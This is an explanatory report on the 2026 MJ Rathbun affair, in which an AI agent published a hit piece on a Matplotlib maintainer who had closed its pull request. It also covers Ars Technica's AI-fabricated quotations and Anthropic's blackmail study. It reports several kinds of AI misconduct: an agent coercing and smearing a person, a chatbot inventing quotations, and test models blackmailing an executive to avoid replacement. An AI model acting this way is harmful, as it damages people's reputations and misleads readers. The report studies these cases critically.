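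A cryptocurrency called RATHBUN appeared one or two hours after the story began to spread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Its creators could have made money from a "pump and dump", by talking up the coin's price and then selling. If the agent's operator had created the coin, they would have had a motive for staging the affair. Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders are the likelier explanation. The timing supports him, since anyone who read Hacker News could have launched a coin that quickly. The agent's About page did mention earning cryptocurrency, but Shambaugh reports no evidence connecting the coin to the operator.

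### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh puts the chance of autonomy at 75 percent, of an order at 20 percent and of an impostor at 5 percent. Since the log makes an impostor so unlikely, a more useful figure is the chance of autonomy if an agent existed at all. That means leaving out the last 5 percent and dividing by what remains:

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.20) = 0.79

If there was an agent, these odds imply about a 79 percent chance that it acted autonomously and a 21 percent chance that it followed an order. The odds are one man's judgment. When he spoke to Weiss in March, he said only that the operator's account was "more probable than not".

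Most of the evidence that the agent acted on its own, rather than on an order, comes from the operator or from a machine the operator controlled. It consists mainly of the operator's denial, the published SOUL.md and the agent's muddled comment about later guidance. The denial alone is very weak evidence, because an operator who had ordered the attack would also have denied it.

The details of the operator's statement are stronger evidence. The operator admitted telling the agent "respond how you want", ignoring its reports and keeping it running. Someone inventing an excuse could have made the operator sound more careful. But negligence is much easier to admit than ordering the agent to smear a volunteer.

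People who ran similar agents offer some independent support for the view that the agent acted on its own. In a comment on The Shamblog, Daniele Salvatore Albano described letting an agent trade about $200 of cryptocurrency and manage its own blog, then waking on Valentine's Day to find a post that Albano had not asked for, about the agent's relationship with its portfolio. This kind of software can therefore publish an odd blog post unprompted. But Albano also wrote that it was hard to imagine the agent becoming aggressive on its own.

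It is still more likely that the agent decided on the attack by itself. It had a schedule, a blog, a combative character and permission to answer people as it liked, so it needed no further instruction. But the 79 percent estimate depends heavily on how much one trusts the operator, who is anonymous and has a reason to lie. The estimate should be lower for anyone who gives the operator's word no weight.

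### The case for a human hand

One reason to doubt that the agent decided on the attack by itself is that people often write angry posts about rejected code, whereas in February 2026 nobody had confirmed a case of an agent outside a laboratory researching a critic, attacking them and then apologizing, all on its own initiative. The blogger chaosguru notes in *Who opened the door?* that the Matplotlib incident would be the first, "If it was actually autonomous." Shambaugh also lists the lack of precedent as evidence for an impostor.

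The lack of precedent has some force as an argument, but agents with this much freedom had been common for only a few weeks, so there had been little time for precedents. An agent carrying out such an attack on its operator's orders would have been nearly as new as one doing so by itself. The lack of precedent is therefore stronger evidence for an impostor than for an order from the operator, and the activity log makes an impostor very unlikely. The Tsinghua study of Moltbook, which Shambaugh also cites as evidence for an impostor, is of little help here.

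In the comments on The Shamblog, a reader called Évelyne argued that the attack differed too much in tone from the rest of the agent's blog for the agent to have written it unprompted. She suggested that the operator had created a character they enjoyed playing, and that contributing to real software made playing it more absorbing. Then Matplotlib turned the character away because it was an AI. An operator who identified with the character would have felt hurt, and could have retaliated through it with a single prompt. She compared this to Eurisko, an early AI program that became famous for finding a strategy for a game. In her view, that strategy came from an intense exchange between the program and its human user.

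Évelyne's theory explains why the attack reads as though someone had taken the closure personally. It does not require a long-planned hoax, and it fits the entire activity log. But a language model can write in a wounded voice without anyone feeling wounded, and SOUL.md gives it a character who would take the closure personally. Évelyne anticipated this objection. She doubted whether the published file was real and whether a model such as Claude Opus would sustain the role so well without help. Nobody can check whether the file is real. How well a model would sustain the role depends on the model, and the operator, who used several, did not say which one wrote the attack.

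The operator's own statement gives the sceptics some support. It says that the agent reported comments on its pull requests, and that the operator "usually" told it to respond by itself. The closing comment was the kind of comment the agent reported, so the operator may have known about the closure before the attack appeared, and may have answered differently this time. The log also shows that less than an hour after the attack, the agent changed its website to show the date and time of each post. The operator followed the agent by reading that blog and may have asked for the change, but the agent could also have thought of it unaided. If the operator did ask, they were paying attention that night, although they could still have missed the attack.

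The theory that the incident was a hoax is harder to defend. One reader suggested that an opponent of AI had staged it to discredit the technology, and another that a person had written the post and sent it through a chatbot to hide their identity. In either case, the hoaxer would also have had to arrange days of genuine coding work, most of which nobody would have noticed.

### How much depends on the answer

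Shambaugh has argued throughout that the answer matters less than people think, calling it "a distinction with little difference" on The Shamblog. If a person ordered the attack, anyone can now use an agent to harass strangers with little effort and without being traced. If the agent acted alone, software attacked a human who stood in the way of its goal. In a later post, Shambaugh asked which of the two was worse.

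He is largely right for someone in his position, because either way the post did the same damage to his name and took the same work to answer. He is also right that the two dangers can exist together. He writes in the fourth post that if an agent can end up writing such an attack by accident, someone who wanted one could easily get it.

If the operator ordered the attack, the incident gives no reason to think that other agents will attack people without being told to. Shambaugh introduced the incident as a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild", but if the agent was following orders, it did what its user wanted, and the case is mainly one of misuse.

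The answer also matters for judging who is likely to cause the next attack. If a malicious operator was behind this one, the risk grows with the number of people who want to hurt somebody. If the agent acted alone, any well-meaning owner of a badly configured agent could cause another, and there are far more such owners than malicious ones. A reader called ag objected that treating the two cases alike helps people who misuse AI, because they can pass off deliberate behaviour as a technical error.

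chaosguru draws the contrast in terms of remedies. A rogue AI is an engineering problem that someone can patch, retrain or shut down, while a person hiding behind an agent is a problem of governance. The first half is too optimistic about OpenClaw, since no company could have shut MJ Rathbun down completely. But the remedies do differ. If OpenClaw had asked the operator to approve each post before it went online, a careless operator might have read this one and stopped it, whereas a malicious operator would have clicked "yes".

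### The records that would settle it

Daniel Feenberg wrote in a comment on Schneier's post, "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt." The prompt is everything the model received before it wrote the attack, including SOUL.md, the agent's notes, Shambaugh's comment and any message from the operator.

Several people or companies may have held part of it:

| Record | Who could have held it | What it would show |
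|---|---|---|
| The agent's session logs | The operator, on the deleted server or in a copy | Every message and command before 5:21 UTC |
| The operator's chat history | The operator and perhaps the messaging company | Whether an order or approval came before the attack |
| The model's input and output | The company whose model wrote the attack, if it kept them | The full prompt, from a source with no stake in the story |
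| Earlier versions of SOUL.md | The operator, if any copies survive | When "Don't stand down" and similar lines appeared |
| GitHub's internal access records | GitHub | Whether the account's actions came from one machine or several |

The model company's record would be the most convincing, because the operator could not have edited it. If the operator used a local model that night, no such record exists. The chat history would be nearly as convincing if the messaging company could confirm that it was complete. Otherwise, the operator could delete an incriminating message and publish the rest. GitHub's records could disprove the impostor theory, but they would not contain an order sent through a private chat.

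Even without these records, researchers could give several models the published SOUL.md and Shambaugh's closing comment many times and count how often an agent writes an attack. Frequent attacks would make it more believable that the agent decided by itself, while none in a thousand runs would strengthen the case that someone ordered the attack. The evidence would still be indirect, because the agent's notes from its first ten days are missing and nobody has said which model to test.

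## How did readers, the press and Stuart Russell react?

Many readers were alarmed, some found the affair funny, and a minority took the agent's side. The press mostly presented it as a warning about AI. The Wall Street Journal was careful about whether the agent had acted alone, but Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, told an audience in New Delhi that no human had told the agent to write the attack.

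### From Hacker News to the newspapers

The story reached the top of Hacker News on February 12, the day Shambaugh published his first account. The discussions there received about 3,000 user votes, according to Longterm Wiki. The closed pull request received more than 180 comments before Matplotlib's maintainers locked the thread.

Shambaugh had wanted attention for his side. In *Revenge of the Angry Bot*, an annotated copy of a New York Times column, Elizabeth Spiers quotes him explaining that he spent hours that day drafting his post to establish "a strong counternarrative". He had some reason to hurry because, as he told the Washington radio station WTOP, the attack was on the first page of Google results for his name a day after it appeared.

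The Register and Fast Company were among the first outlets to follow, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV published a report by February 13. Its source was MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. The Wall Street Journal interviewed Shambaugh and ran its article by February 15. Spiers's column appeared later in February, and MIT Technology Review and WTOP covered the case in March.

### Alarm, jokes and a defence of the agent

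On Hacker News, japhyr pointed out that this agent had at least done everything in public. Another agent could do the same research and then write privately to a maintainer's colleagues or employer.

Many of the replies to japhyr were about how politely Shambaugh had replied to the agent. The user brhaeh disliked his politeness, especially his remark that Matplotlib's policies would adapt as AI improved, because it "legitimizes AI". Another, oconnor663, had felt the same at first but noted that Shambaugh became firmer further down, where he called the attack wholly inappropriate. A third, adharmad, would have blocked the agent without replying, because it could argue indefinitely, unlike a volunteer. Blocking would have saved Shambaugh time, but his reply also reached the people following the thread, who had just read an accusation against him.

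After coming forward, the operator drew anger from commenters on The Shamblog. Mark likened the operator's defence to that of someone who pulled a trigger without looking and so didn't feel responsible for what the bullet hit. Criticas thought it was closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. The two comparisons assign quite different degrees of blame, and the second fits the operator's own account better.

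Others mainly treated the incident as a joke. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) remarked that *Terminator* would have been less fun if Skynet, the film's murderous computer system, had stuck to "writing petty blog hit pieces". In *AI agent seemingly tries to shame open source developer*, a thread on the Godot game engine's forum, a developer advised approving every pull request to avoid offending Skynet, then asked any AI reading this to leave the joke out of its "future human purge ratings". The Linux news site LWN titled its report *Do androids dream of accepted pull requests?* and said that an AI bot attacking a maintainer "was not on our bingo card for 2026".

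In *Misaligned PRs*, a blogger called Matt mocked a solemn comment under Shambaugh's first post. The commenter, apparently a bot, had vowed to keep speaking when the world preferred silence. Matt added a line in the style of *Braveheart*: "They may take our pull requests, but they'll never take… our freedom!" Even so, Matt thought the incident was a sign of AI misbehaviour "breaking containment".

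Shambaugh told WTOP that the attack had made him laugh too and read like the rant of an angry toddler with full command of English. But he still considered it "a big deal" because it was tied to his real name.

On The Shamblog, nstp mocked Shambaugh for arguing with a program. "There is NO ONE THERE," nstp wrote, predicting that the publicity would only make more people associate Shambaugh with the quarrel. Mons replied that this was exactly the worry, since the damage could be real even if no person was behind it.

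The agent also had sincere defenders. John, who had argued that Matplotlib should have rejected the code on performance grounds, called such agents "a victim" rather than malicious. On Hacker News, one commenter asked people to replace "AI" with any other group and see how the refusal sounded. The commenter thought the agent's personal insults had undermined a fair complaint about discrimination, and later apologized to Shambaugh for their own tone.

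Some readers found the comparison offensive to people who have suffered real discrimination. The best answer came from someone who accepted the exercise and substituted experienced Matplotlib maintainers, who were also supposed to leave beginners' issues alone, which nobody would call prejudice.

### The "quarter of the comments"

In his second post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh wrote that the attack had been "effective". About a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full GitHub thread. He thought these commenters were persuaded because the attack was emotionally compelling and because refuting a false claim takes far more work than making one (the "bullshit asymmetry principle"), not because they were foolish.

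The estimate is Shambaugh's impression. He did not say how many comments he had read, or where, or what counted as siding with the agent. He was also the target, and may have remembered hostile comments more easily.

Even an exact count of comments would not show what share of readers the attack persuaded, because one side may be more likely to comment. Suppose 1,000 people read the attack and it persuades 100 of them. If one in 20 of those 100 comments, but only one in 60 of the other 900 does, there will be 5 comments for the agent and 15 against it. A quarter of the comments would then favour the agent, although it had persuaded only a tenth of the readers. If its supporters were less likely to comment than its critics, the comments would understate its support.

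Siding with the agent also doesn't mean believing what it wrote about Shambaugh. John thought the closure was badly handled, but he didn't accuse Shambaugh of insecurity or fear in his comment. A reader could support "judge the code, not the coder" after reading everything on both sides, because that view doesn't depend on the agent's claims about Shambaugh.

His observation about direct links is more informative, because it suggests that people sided with whichever account they read first. That is plausible, since the attack presented Shambaugh's wish to help human contributors learn as an excuse. But people may also have shared the agent's post directly in places where readers already liked AI. To separate the two effects, a researcher could randomly assign people to read either the attack or Shambaugh's account, then ask what they thought of him.

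The estimate was soon treated as a firm figure. A comment under the same post, signed by an OpenClaw agent called Ember and posted by its owner, referred to "the 25% persuasion rate", though Shambaugh had not reported a persuasion rate. The measure is also weak because some of the commenters, like Ember, were not people. Under Shambaugh's fourth post, readers accused one another of being bots, and someone defended one of the accused by citing that reader's code as evidence that they were human.

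WTOP reported in March that people still believed the agent's version, but gave no figure.

### How the press described the agent

The Wall Street Journal used the incident as the opening example in an article about growing anxiety over AI, headlined "When AI Bots Start Bullying Humans, Even Silicon Valley Gets Rattled". The financial blog MishTalk reprinted much of the article in *AI Bot Gets Mad at Human for Rejecting its Code*. The Journal was more careful in the text than in the headline, calling the agent "apparently autonomous" and saying it wasn't clear "who—if anyone" had given the agent its mission, or why it had become aggressive. But the article then turns to resignations at OpenAI, predicted layoffs and the pace of AI progress, so a reader could easily see the agent's one blog post as part of the same problem. Shambaugh encouraged this reading by telling the newspaper, "Right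 now this is a baby version."

The article annoyed the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. In *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human?* (2026), the group called the article evidence of a public relations campaign by Anthropic, mainly because a large picture of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appeared in the middle. The group argued that an AI's apparent autonomy tends to vanish once researchers disclose how they set up an experiment. It then asked whether the Rathbun incident had also been an experiment, whether Shambaugh had taken part in it, and what connection he had to Anthropic.

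Anyone could have answered several of these questions by February 15. The pull request was on Matplotlib's real GitHub page, the agent's blog was public, and Shambaugh had explained who he was. A picture was also very weak evidence of a campaign, since the newspaper had interviewed Shambaugh. But the group was right to ask which model had written the attack and whether a human had told the agent to blog. The operator answered the second question about two days later, but the model is still unknown.

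Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* made a better case for scepticism, because it drew on the agent's blog. Before the attack, the blog carried a post called "Today's Topic", a template with blanks for a subject, a key insight and an "interesting finding" that had changed the writer's thinking. Gizmodo inferred that somebody had directed the agent to describe routine bug fixes as a series of discoveries, and so to "churn out hyperbolic blog posts under tight constraints", which would mean a careless person was to blame.

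In a later statement, the operator confirmed the instruction to blog frequently but described loose supervision rather than tight constraints. The agent could also have written the template itself. A template for finding lessons in everything helps explain the blog's breathless tone, but not why the agent attacked a maintainer.

Gizmodo also complained that about half of the Journal's article covered Anthropic's safety work, including a simulation in which Claude was willing to blackmail users. The excerpt of the article on MishTalk gives OpenAI more space than Anthropic, but it lacks the blackmail passage that Gizmodo quotes.

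In the New York Times column "The Rise of the Bratty Machines", Spiers portrayed the agent as a badly behaved child. Spiers wrote that MJ Rathbun was "by all indications" autonomous and that its "bratty wrath" illustrated what happens when companies release agents without guardrails. To explain why companies do this, Spiers used the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance", which describes people coming to accept an unsafe practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. The phrase fits how the operator let the agent answer strangers unsupervised, but it doesn't explain why the operator kept the agent running after the attack, when something plainly had gone wrong.

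The column repeatedly describes the agent as angry. In a note added to the newsletter version, Spiers assumed everyone understood that bots have no emotions or motives and only predict the next token. Newspaper readers would have needed that note more than newsletter subscribers did.

MIT Technology Review instead presented the case as part of the history of online harassment, with the headline *Online harassment is entering its AI era* (Huckins, 2026). In that context, it matters less whether the agent has a mind of its own. This is close to Shambaugh's view that the harm is the same whoever started it.

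The trade press was more careful in its articles than in its headlines. Mossdorf's *WTF*, on the German technology site heise, said an OpenClaw bot had "apparently" published the attack. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* called the case another agent "going rogue" but said only that the agent had "reportedly" posted the piece. The blogger Theahura called the agent's SOUL.md tame, but the same post, 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, was otherwise alarmed. It described the attack as, as far as the writer knew, the first case of a rogue AI "causing active harm to a real person".

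WTOP made the strongest claim, reporting in March, in Shambaugh's words, that the agent had been "acting completely autonomously". It did not indicate that this was disputed. By then Shambaugh had published an estimate that gave a one in four chance that the agent had not acted completely autonomously.

### Errors that spread

Some outlets also got plain facts wrong. The table includes AInauten's *An AI Agent Blackmailed a Developer. Now What?*, which a news aggregator reproduced, and *Artificial Intelligence is taking revenge, published "hit piece" against developer* (2026), from the regional Indian newspaper Kerala Kaumudi. NDTV's entry comes from *We Are Losing Control*, its report on Russell's talk.

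| Source | What it reported | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AInauten | The agent "blackmailed" a developer. | It published the attack without first making a threat. |
| NDTV | The agent removed the attack after a backlash. | The attack stayed online after the apology. |
| WTOP | Matplotlib accepts only code made by humans. | Matplotlib required a person who understood the code. |
| Kerala Kaumudi | The agent had been active since November 2025. | OpenClaw dates from that month. The agent's GitHub account was ten days old. |
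| Spiers | The agent gave itself the instruction "Don't stand down". | Nobody has established who wrote that line. |

The mistaken claim that the incident was blackmail probably came from Shambaugh's own summary, which said the incident raised concerns about agents "executing blackmail threats". He was referring to what other agents might do in future. MJ Rathbun's attack wasn't blackmail because the agent never offered to keep quiet in return for something.

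NDTV's error makes the agent's apology look more sincere by implying that the attack was taken down. Longterm Wiki similarly says the post was later "removed or renamed". Spiers's error changes the story more, because attributing "Don't stand down" to the agent suggests that it made itself more combative. If anything, the evidence suggests that a human wrote that line.

The most embarrassing error was at Ars Technica, which withdrew its article because AI had invented the quotations from Shambaugh.

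### Stuart Russell in New Delhi

Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, author of one of the field's standard textbooks, and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to NDTV (2026), he spoke on February 18 at a summit it was hosting in a New Delhi hotel. Kerala Kaumudi reported his remarks the next day, but NDTV's report quotes them at greater length.

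In that report, Russell describes "a gentleman who runs a Python repository" and who rejected code from an AI system. He says the system then wrote a public post "smearing this gentleman" in revenge, and adds, "And this was not something that any human being told him to do." "Him" presumably refers to the AI system, and Kerala Kaumudi's version has "it".

Russell's spoken summary had the outline right, with two small slips. Shambaugh was one of dozens of maintainers, not the person in charge, and the remark that submitted code "gets vetted for quality" could suggest that the agent's code had failed on quality, which wasn't the reason Shambaugh gave. His last sentence is a bigger problem, because nobody outside the operator's circle could have known it that week.

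Shambaugh had thought it likely but not certain that no human was involved, and the Wall Street Journal had left the question open. The operator's anonymous denial appeared around February 17, the day before Russell spoke. Russell may have relied on that denial or on the unqualified summary above Shambaugh's first post.

Even if the denial was true, the sentence leaves out much of what a human had told the agent. The operator had told it to blog about its dealings on GitHub and to respond to people as it liked. Russell could have said that, as far as anyone knew, no human had ordered this particular post, and his audience would still have had good reason to be disturbed.

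Russell also said that he receives emails from AI systems that claim to be conscious and demand rights. He again called this "spontaneous behaviour by AI systems" and concluded that "we seem to be in the process, today, of losing control". But an email is no better evidence of spontaneity than a blog post, since a person can ask an agent to send one. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that in the same session he cited Moltbook, where AI systems were "already inventing their own religion" and proposing a language humans couldn't read. Researchers had already shown that people could post there as any agent.

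Russell's main argument doesn't depend on any of these examples. He asked how humans can keep power over machines more intelligent than themselves, a question he traced to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing. MJ Rathbun, however, was not more intelligent than Matplotlib's maintainers. At the separate AI Impact Summit in the city that week, Russell told the news agency AFP that governments were letting companies play Russian roulette with humanity. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), which reports that interview, doesn't mention Shambaugh.

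At its summit, NDTV asked Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, whether AI could escape human control. Lehane took "a little bit more of an optimistic view" and pointed to the safety mechanisms that OpenAI builds into its models before release. The safety mechanisms in the model that wrote the February 11 post, whichever company made it, did not prevent the post.

Kerala Kaumudi presented Russell's account as a "revelation" that AI was working on its own and surpassing human capabilities. It reported that no human had told the agent to attack Shambaugh, but did not mention that an anonymous operator had come forward or that Shambaugh had acknowledged a human might have ordered the attack.

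## How did Ars Technica come to print invented quotations?

Ars Technica, a technology news site, printed sentences written by ChatGPT as quotations from Shambaugh. Its senior AI reporter, Benj Edwards, later explained that he had pasted Shambaugh's blog post into ChatGPT while ill and had mistaken its paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. Ars removed the article less than two hours after publishing it.

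### What Shambaugh supposedly wrote

Edwards wrote the article with Kyle Orland, the site's senior gaming editor. The Shamblog reproduces one of the invented quotations, in which Shambaugh warns that AI agents "can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, from the technology news site 404 Media, reports another, in which he predicts that "the boundary between human intent and machine output" will become harder to trace.

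Both sentences are believable summaries of his worries, but they don't sound like him. His real post was about what had happened to him. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes him as writing that the agent "went out to the broader internet to research my personal information". The invented sentences turn this into a general remark about technology.

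Nobody from Ars contacted Shambaugh before publication. He pointed out the false quotations in a comment under the article, according to OSNews, a site about operating systems. One reader of his blog wondered whether he had edited the post after Ars copied from it, but concluded that he hadn't.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, February 13, 2:40 p.m. | Ars publishes the article. |
| Friday, February 13, 4:22 p.m. | Ars removes it. A staff member tells readers on the site's forum that an investigation has begun. |
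| Sunday, February 15, after 1 p.m. | Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, admits in a note that the quotations were fabricated. |
| Sunday, February 15, 4:02 p.m. | Edwards explains on the social network Bluesky what he did. |
| Friday, February 27 | Ars announces that its review is complete. |

The first two times come from the retraction notice, as quoted in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026). MediaPost dates the notice to that Friday, but 404 Media found only a dead link on Sunday, so Ars probably posted the notice later. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) reports that Ars removed the article two days after publication, which conflicts with the notice. The two-day figure may mistakenly come from the date of Fisher's note.

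### Edwards's explanation and Shambaugh's guess

Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* has the fullest version of Edwards's statement. He said he had COVID and was working from bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's "new blog post" to a draft from Thursday. That post was presumably Shambaugh's first account, since the second discusses the Ars article.

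Edwards tried an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, that was meant to extract word-for-word passages from the post for his outline. The tool refused, which he attributed to restrictions on content about harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of it. He put the supposed quotations in his notes and then in the article without checking them against the blog.

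Before Edwards came forward, Shambaugh had guessed at a different cause. His blog blocks AI programs from automatically copying its pages, and he had tried the day before to turn the block off but couldn't work out how. He thought the reporters had asked a chatbot to fetch quotations or write the whole article, and that it had invented plausible quotations when it couldn't open the page.

If Edwards pasted in the text, the block can't have been the reason, because ChatGPT already had the post. The quotations fit his account fairly well. The one about researching individuals closely follows the events in Shambaugh's post, as a paraphrase would. This resemblance is only modest evidence, though, because a chatbot without access to the post could have picked up the subject from Edwards's question.

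The two explanations call for different precautions. If the block had caused the error, a reporter could avoid a repeat by giving the chatbot the source, but Edwards had already done that. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and NotebookLM a reporting task based on up to 300 documents about TikTok's legal troubles in the United States. Even with the documents, the tools added descriptions of sources that the documents did not support and turned attributed opinions into general statements. Most of the errors did not involve invented names or numbers.

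That second error is close to what happened to Shambaugh's account of his own experience, which makes Edwards's explanation more believable. But a loose summary becomes a false quotation only when a person or program adds quotation marks, and Edwards did not say where the marks came from. He also did not say what he had typed into ChatGPT. Asking why another tool had refused would not normally produce a set of quotations, so he may have gone on to ask for the passages that the first tool was supposed to find. The chat would show whether he did, but he did not include it in his statement.

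The refusal is easier to believe, because Shambaugh found that chatbots often cut off the conversation when he asked them to research the affair. He attributed this to their safety filters. Two readers of The Shamblog suggested that Claude had another reason to refuse, since people had been posting a string of characters that triggers its refusals all over the agent's GitHub pages. That would not explain Edwards's trouble if his tool read only the blog post.

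Shambaugh's guess kept circulating after the evidence no longer supported it. PC Gamer repeated it without mentioning Edwards's account. Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* (2026) wrongly attributed it to Edwards, reporting that he said the site's code had blocked Claude and that ChatGPT had then made things up.

### The rule, and what happened to Edwards

In his note, Fisher called the quotations a "serious failure of our standards," apologized to readers, and said Ars had also apologized to Shambaugh. He wrote that the site's policy allows AI-generated material only if it is clearly labeled and used for demonstration. Ars had reviewed its recent work and found no other cases.

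Edwards insisted that he and Orland had written the article themselves and that Ars did not publish AI-generated articles. That may be true of the rest of the text, but the quotations were AI-generated and unlabeled, so they broke the rule as Fisher described it. OSNews noticed that this rule covers only what Ars publishes. It does not restrict using AI for research or to summarize a source, which is where Edwards went wrong.

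Fisher also did not explain how the quotations had got through or what Ars would do to prevent a repeat. The technology blog Pixel Envy complained about this in *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, and asked whether anyone at Ars compared quotations with their sources before publication. The question was fair, because Shambaugh's post was public and only a couple of pages long, and searching it for any of the quoted sentences would have taken seconds. Ars later published a reader-facing AI policy, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392* lists among the responses to the affair.

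Ars fired Edwards. Maggie Harrison Dupré of the technology site Futurism first reported the firing, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, and TheWrap reported it afterward. Ars did not confirm it publicly. When its creative director, Aurich Lawson, closed the readers' comment thread on February 27, he wrote that "the appropriate internal steps have been taken" and that Ars did not comment on personnel decisions. By the next day, Edwards's page on the site described him in the past tense. Edwards told Dupré that he could not comment. He had already said that Orland was not to blame and had trusted him to supply accurate quotations.

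Techdirt's readers disagreed about the dismissal. One thought it excessive for a single mistake. Another quoted Jim Salter, a former Ars writer, who had argued that a reporter who publishes such material even once should lose the job. Edwards covered AI and knew that chatbots make things up, which counts against him. Techdirt partly blamed publishers that press reporters for constant output and have cut editing staff. Edwards's statement gives that argument some support, since he said he was finishing a news story with a fever after missing two days of work.

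### "Did not meet our standards"

The retraction notice gave the article's headline, about an AI agent that had "published a hit piece on someone by name", and stated that the story "did not meet our standards". It did not mention the invented quotations. Fisher's note explained that problem on a separate page, so a reader who found only the notice could easily conclude that Ars no longer believed an agent had attacked anyone.

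Shambaugh objected to the wording for this reason. On The Shamblog, he asked Ars to restore the full text and state exactly why it had retracted the article, so that people would not think the error was in "the facts of the broader story". He said some people already thought so, but gave no examples. The agent's attack was still online, and anyone who decided the story was false would have had one less reason to doubt what the agent had written about him.

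Other critics also wanted the article back. Aftermath pointed out that news sites generally correct a faulty story rather than delete it. Salter, quoted in the comments on Techdirt, called the removal a "panic delete" and thought the original should stay available with the errors marked and explained. The reader who quoted him said the replacement page omitted the authors' names and the readers' comments, presumably including the one in which Shambaugh had raised the alarm. Edwards said he had asked his boss to take the article down because he was too ill to fix it.

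Ars would have served Shambaugh better by restoring the article with a plain correction at the top. A person or a program could have copied the false quotations and left out the correction, which is a reason to keep them offline, but deleting the article did not get rid of them. Aftermath and Shambaugh both linked to an archived copy, where anyone could still read the article without Ars's explanation beside it.

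### A publisher that could be held to account

Shambaugh was angry about the quotations but encouraged by how Ars dealt with them. He argued on The Shamblog that the affair showed society's systems of trust and reputation working. Ars depends on its readers' trust, so it had a strong reason to admit the error. The more than 1,300 people who commented on its statement knew whom to blame and which principle was at stake. He wrote that there was no such feedback with MJ Rathbun, an untraceable agent that anyone could edit or copy endlessly.

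The outcomes support much of this. Ars took its article down after an hour and 42 minutes, said what was false in it, apologized to Shambaugh by name, and parted with the reporter responsible. MJ Rathbun had apologized without retracting anything, and its operator remained anonymous.

The operator shut the agent down but could start another under a new name the same afternoon, and nobody would connect the two. Edwards can't do that, because his name was on the article and will be on whatever he writes next. Ember, the OpenClaw agent that commented on The Shamblog, missed this difference when it described both fabrications as the work of AI systems that could not be traced to a responsible human. Edwards's statement shows that this was wrong about Ars. The AI Incident Database lists ChatGPT as the system involved but classifies the main cause as human and unintentional.

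Ars published the invented quotations despite being accountable for its work and having named reporters, a written policy and years of experience covering the risks of AI. Its reputation helped Shambaugh get a quick correction, but only after he noticed the error himself. He knew what he had written and was following the coverage of a widely read story in which he was a central figure. Someone quoted in passing in a less prominent article might never see it.

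A similar case in Europe shows how long that can take. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a journalist describes being one of eight people to whom Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC, attributed invented quotations. Vandermeersch, like Edwards, said he had worked from AI summaries and presented paraphrases as people's own words. The journalist rejected this explanation, having never said anything of the kind. A Dutch freelancer, Menno van den Bos, eventually found fabricated quotations in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 newsletter posts. Meanwhile, the journalist had wasted time searching for the source of a remark they had never made.

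The writer concludes that accountability for false attributions is now "largely illusory", and fears that stray remarks will end up in countless AI-written biographies. The conclusion goes too far if accountability means consequences for the person at fault, because the publisher Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch and Ars fired Edwards. It is more convincing if accountability means repairing the damage, because a publisher can correct its own page but not an archived copy, a chatbot's summary or the memory of a reader who never saw the correction.

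The quotations ChatGPT invented for Shambaugh made him sound blander than he is, but they didn't make him look bad. The doubt that the retraction cast on his story probably hurt him more. If Ars had printed an invented admission that he felt threatened by AI, it would have seemed to confirm the agent's attack, and the archived copy would still carry it under the name of a respected publication.

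## Did the episode turn a laboratory finding into a real danger?

The episode only partly turned a laboratory finding into a real danger. MJ Rathbun's attack was apparently the first known case outside a test in which an AI agent tried to damage the reputation of someone who had turned it down. But Shambaugh compared it with a laboratory finding about blackmail by AI models facing deletion, and MJ Rathbun neither faced deletion nor blackmailed anyone. Later in 2026, other agents came closer to what Shambaugh had warned about, but during tests.

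### "No longer a theoretical threat"

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh called blackmail by AI agents a known theoretical issue. He cited tests at Anthropic in which models had threatened to expose affairs, leaked confidential information and taken lethal actions. "Unfortunately, this is no longer a theoretical threat," he wrote. He believed an AI had tried to "bully its way into your software", and he knew of no earlier case of "this category of misaligned behavior" in the wild.

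Whether Shambaugh was right depends on how broad that category is. Coercion means making somebody change a decision by harming them or threatening to. The February 11 post counts as coercion if the agent published it to get its code accepted, as Shambaugh believes, but not if the agent was only complaining. Shambaugh had fairly good evidence of coercion, but he used it to warn about blackmail, a narrower kind of coercion.

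### The blackmail study

Anthropic published the study, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. Its lead author was Aengus Lynch, an outside researcher then finishing a PhD, according to VentureBeat. The title refers to a model choosing a harmful action by itself to achieve a goal or to keep itself running.

The legal scholar Peter Salib describes the set-up in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025). The researchers told each of 16 models that a company was using it to handle email, and gave it a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. The model could read the fictional company's messages and send its own. One message revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace the model, and another revealed that he was having an affair. In some versions, further messages showed that colleagues had tried and failed to change his mind.

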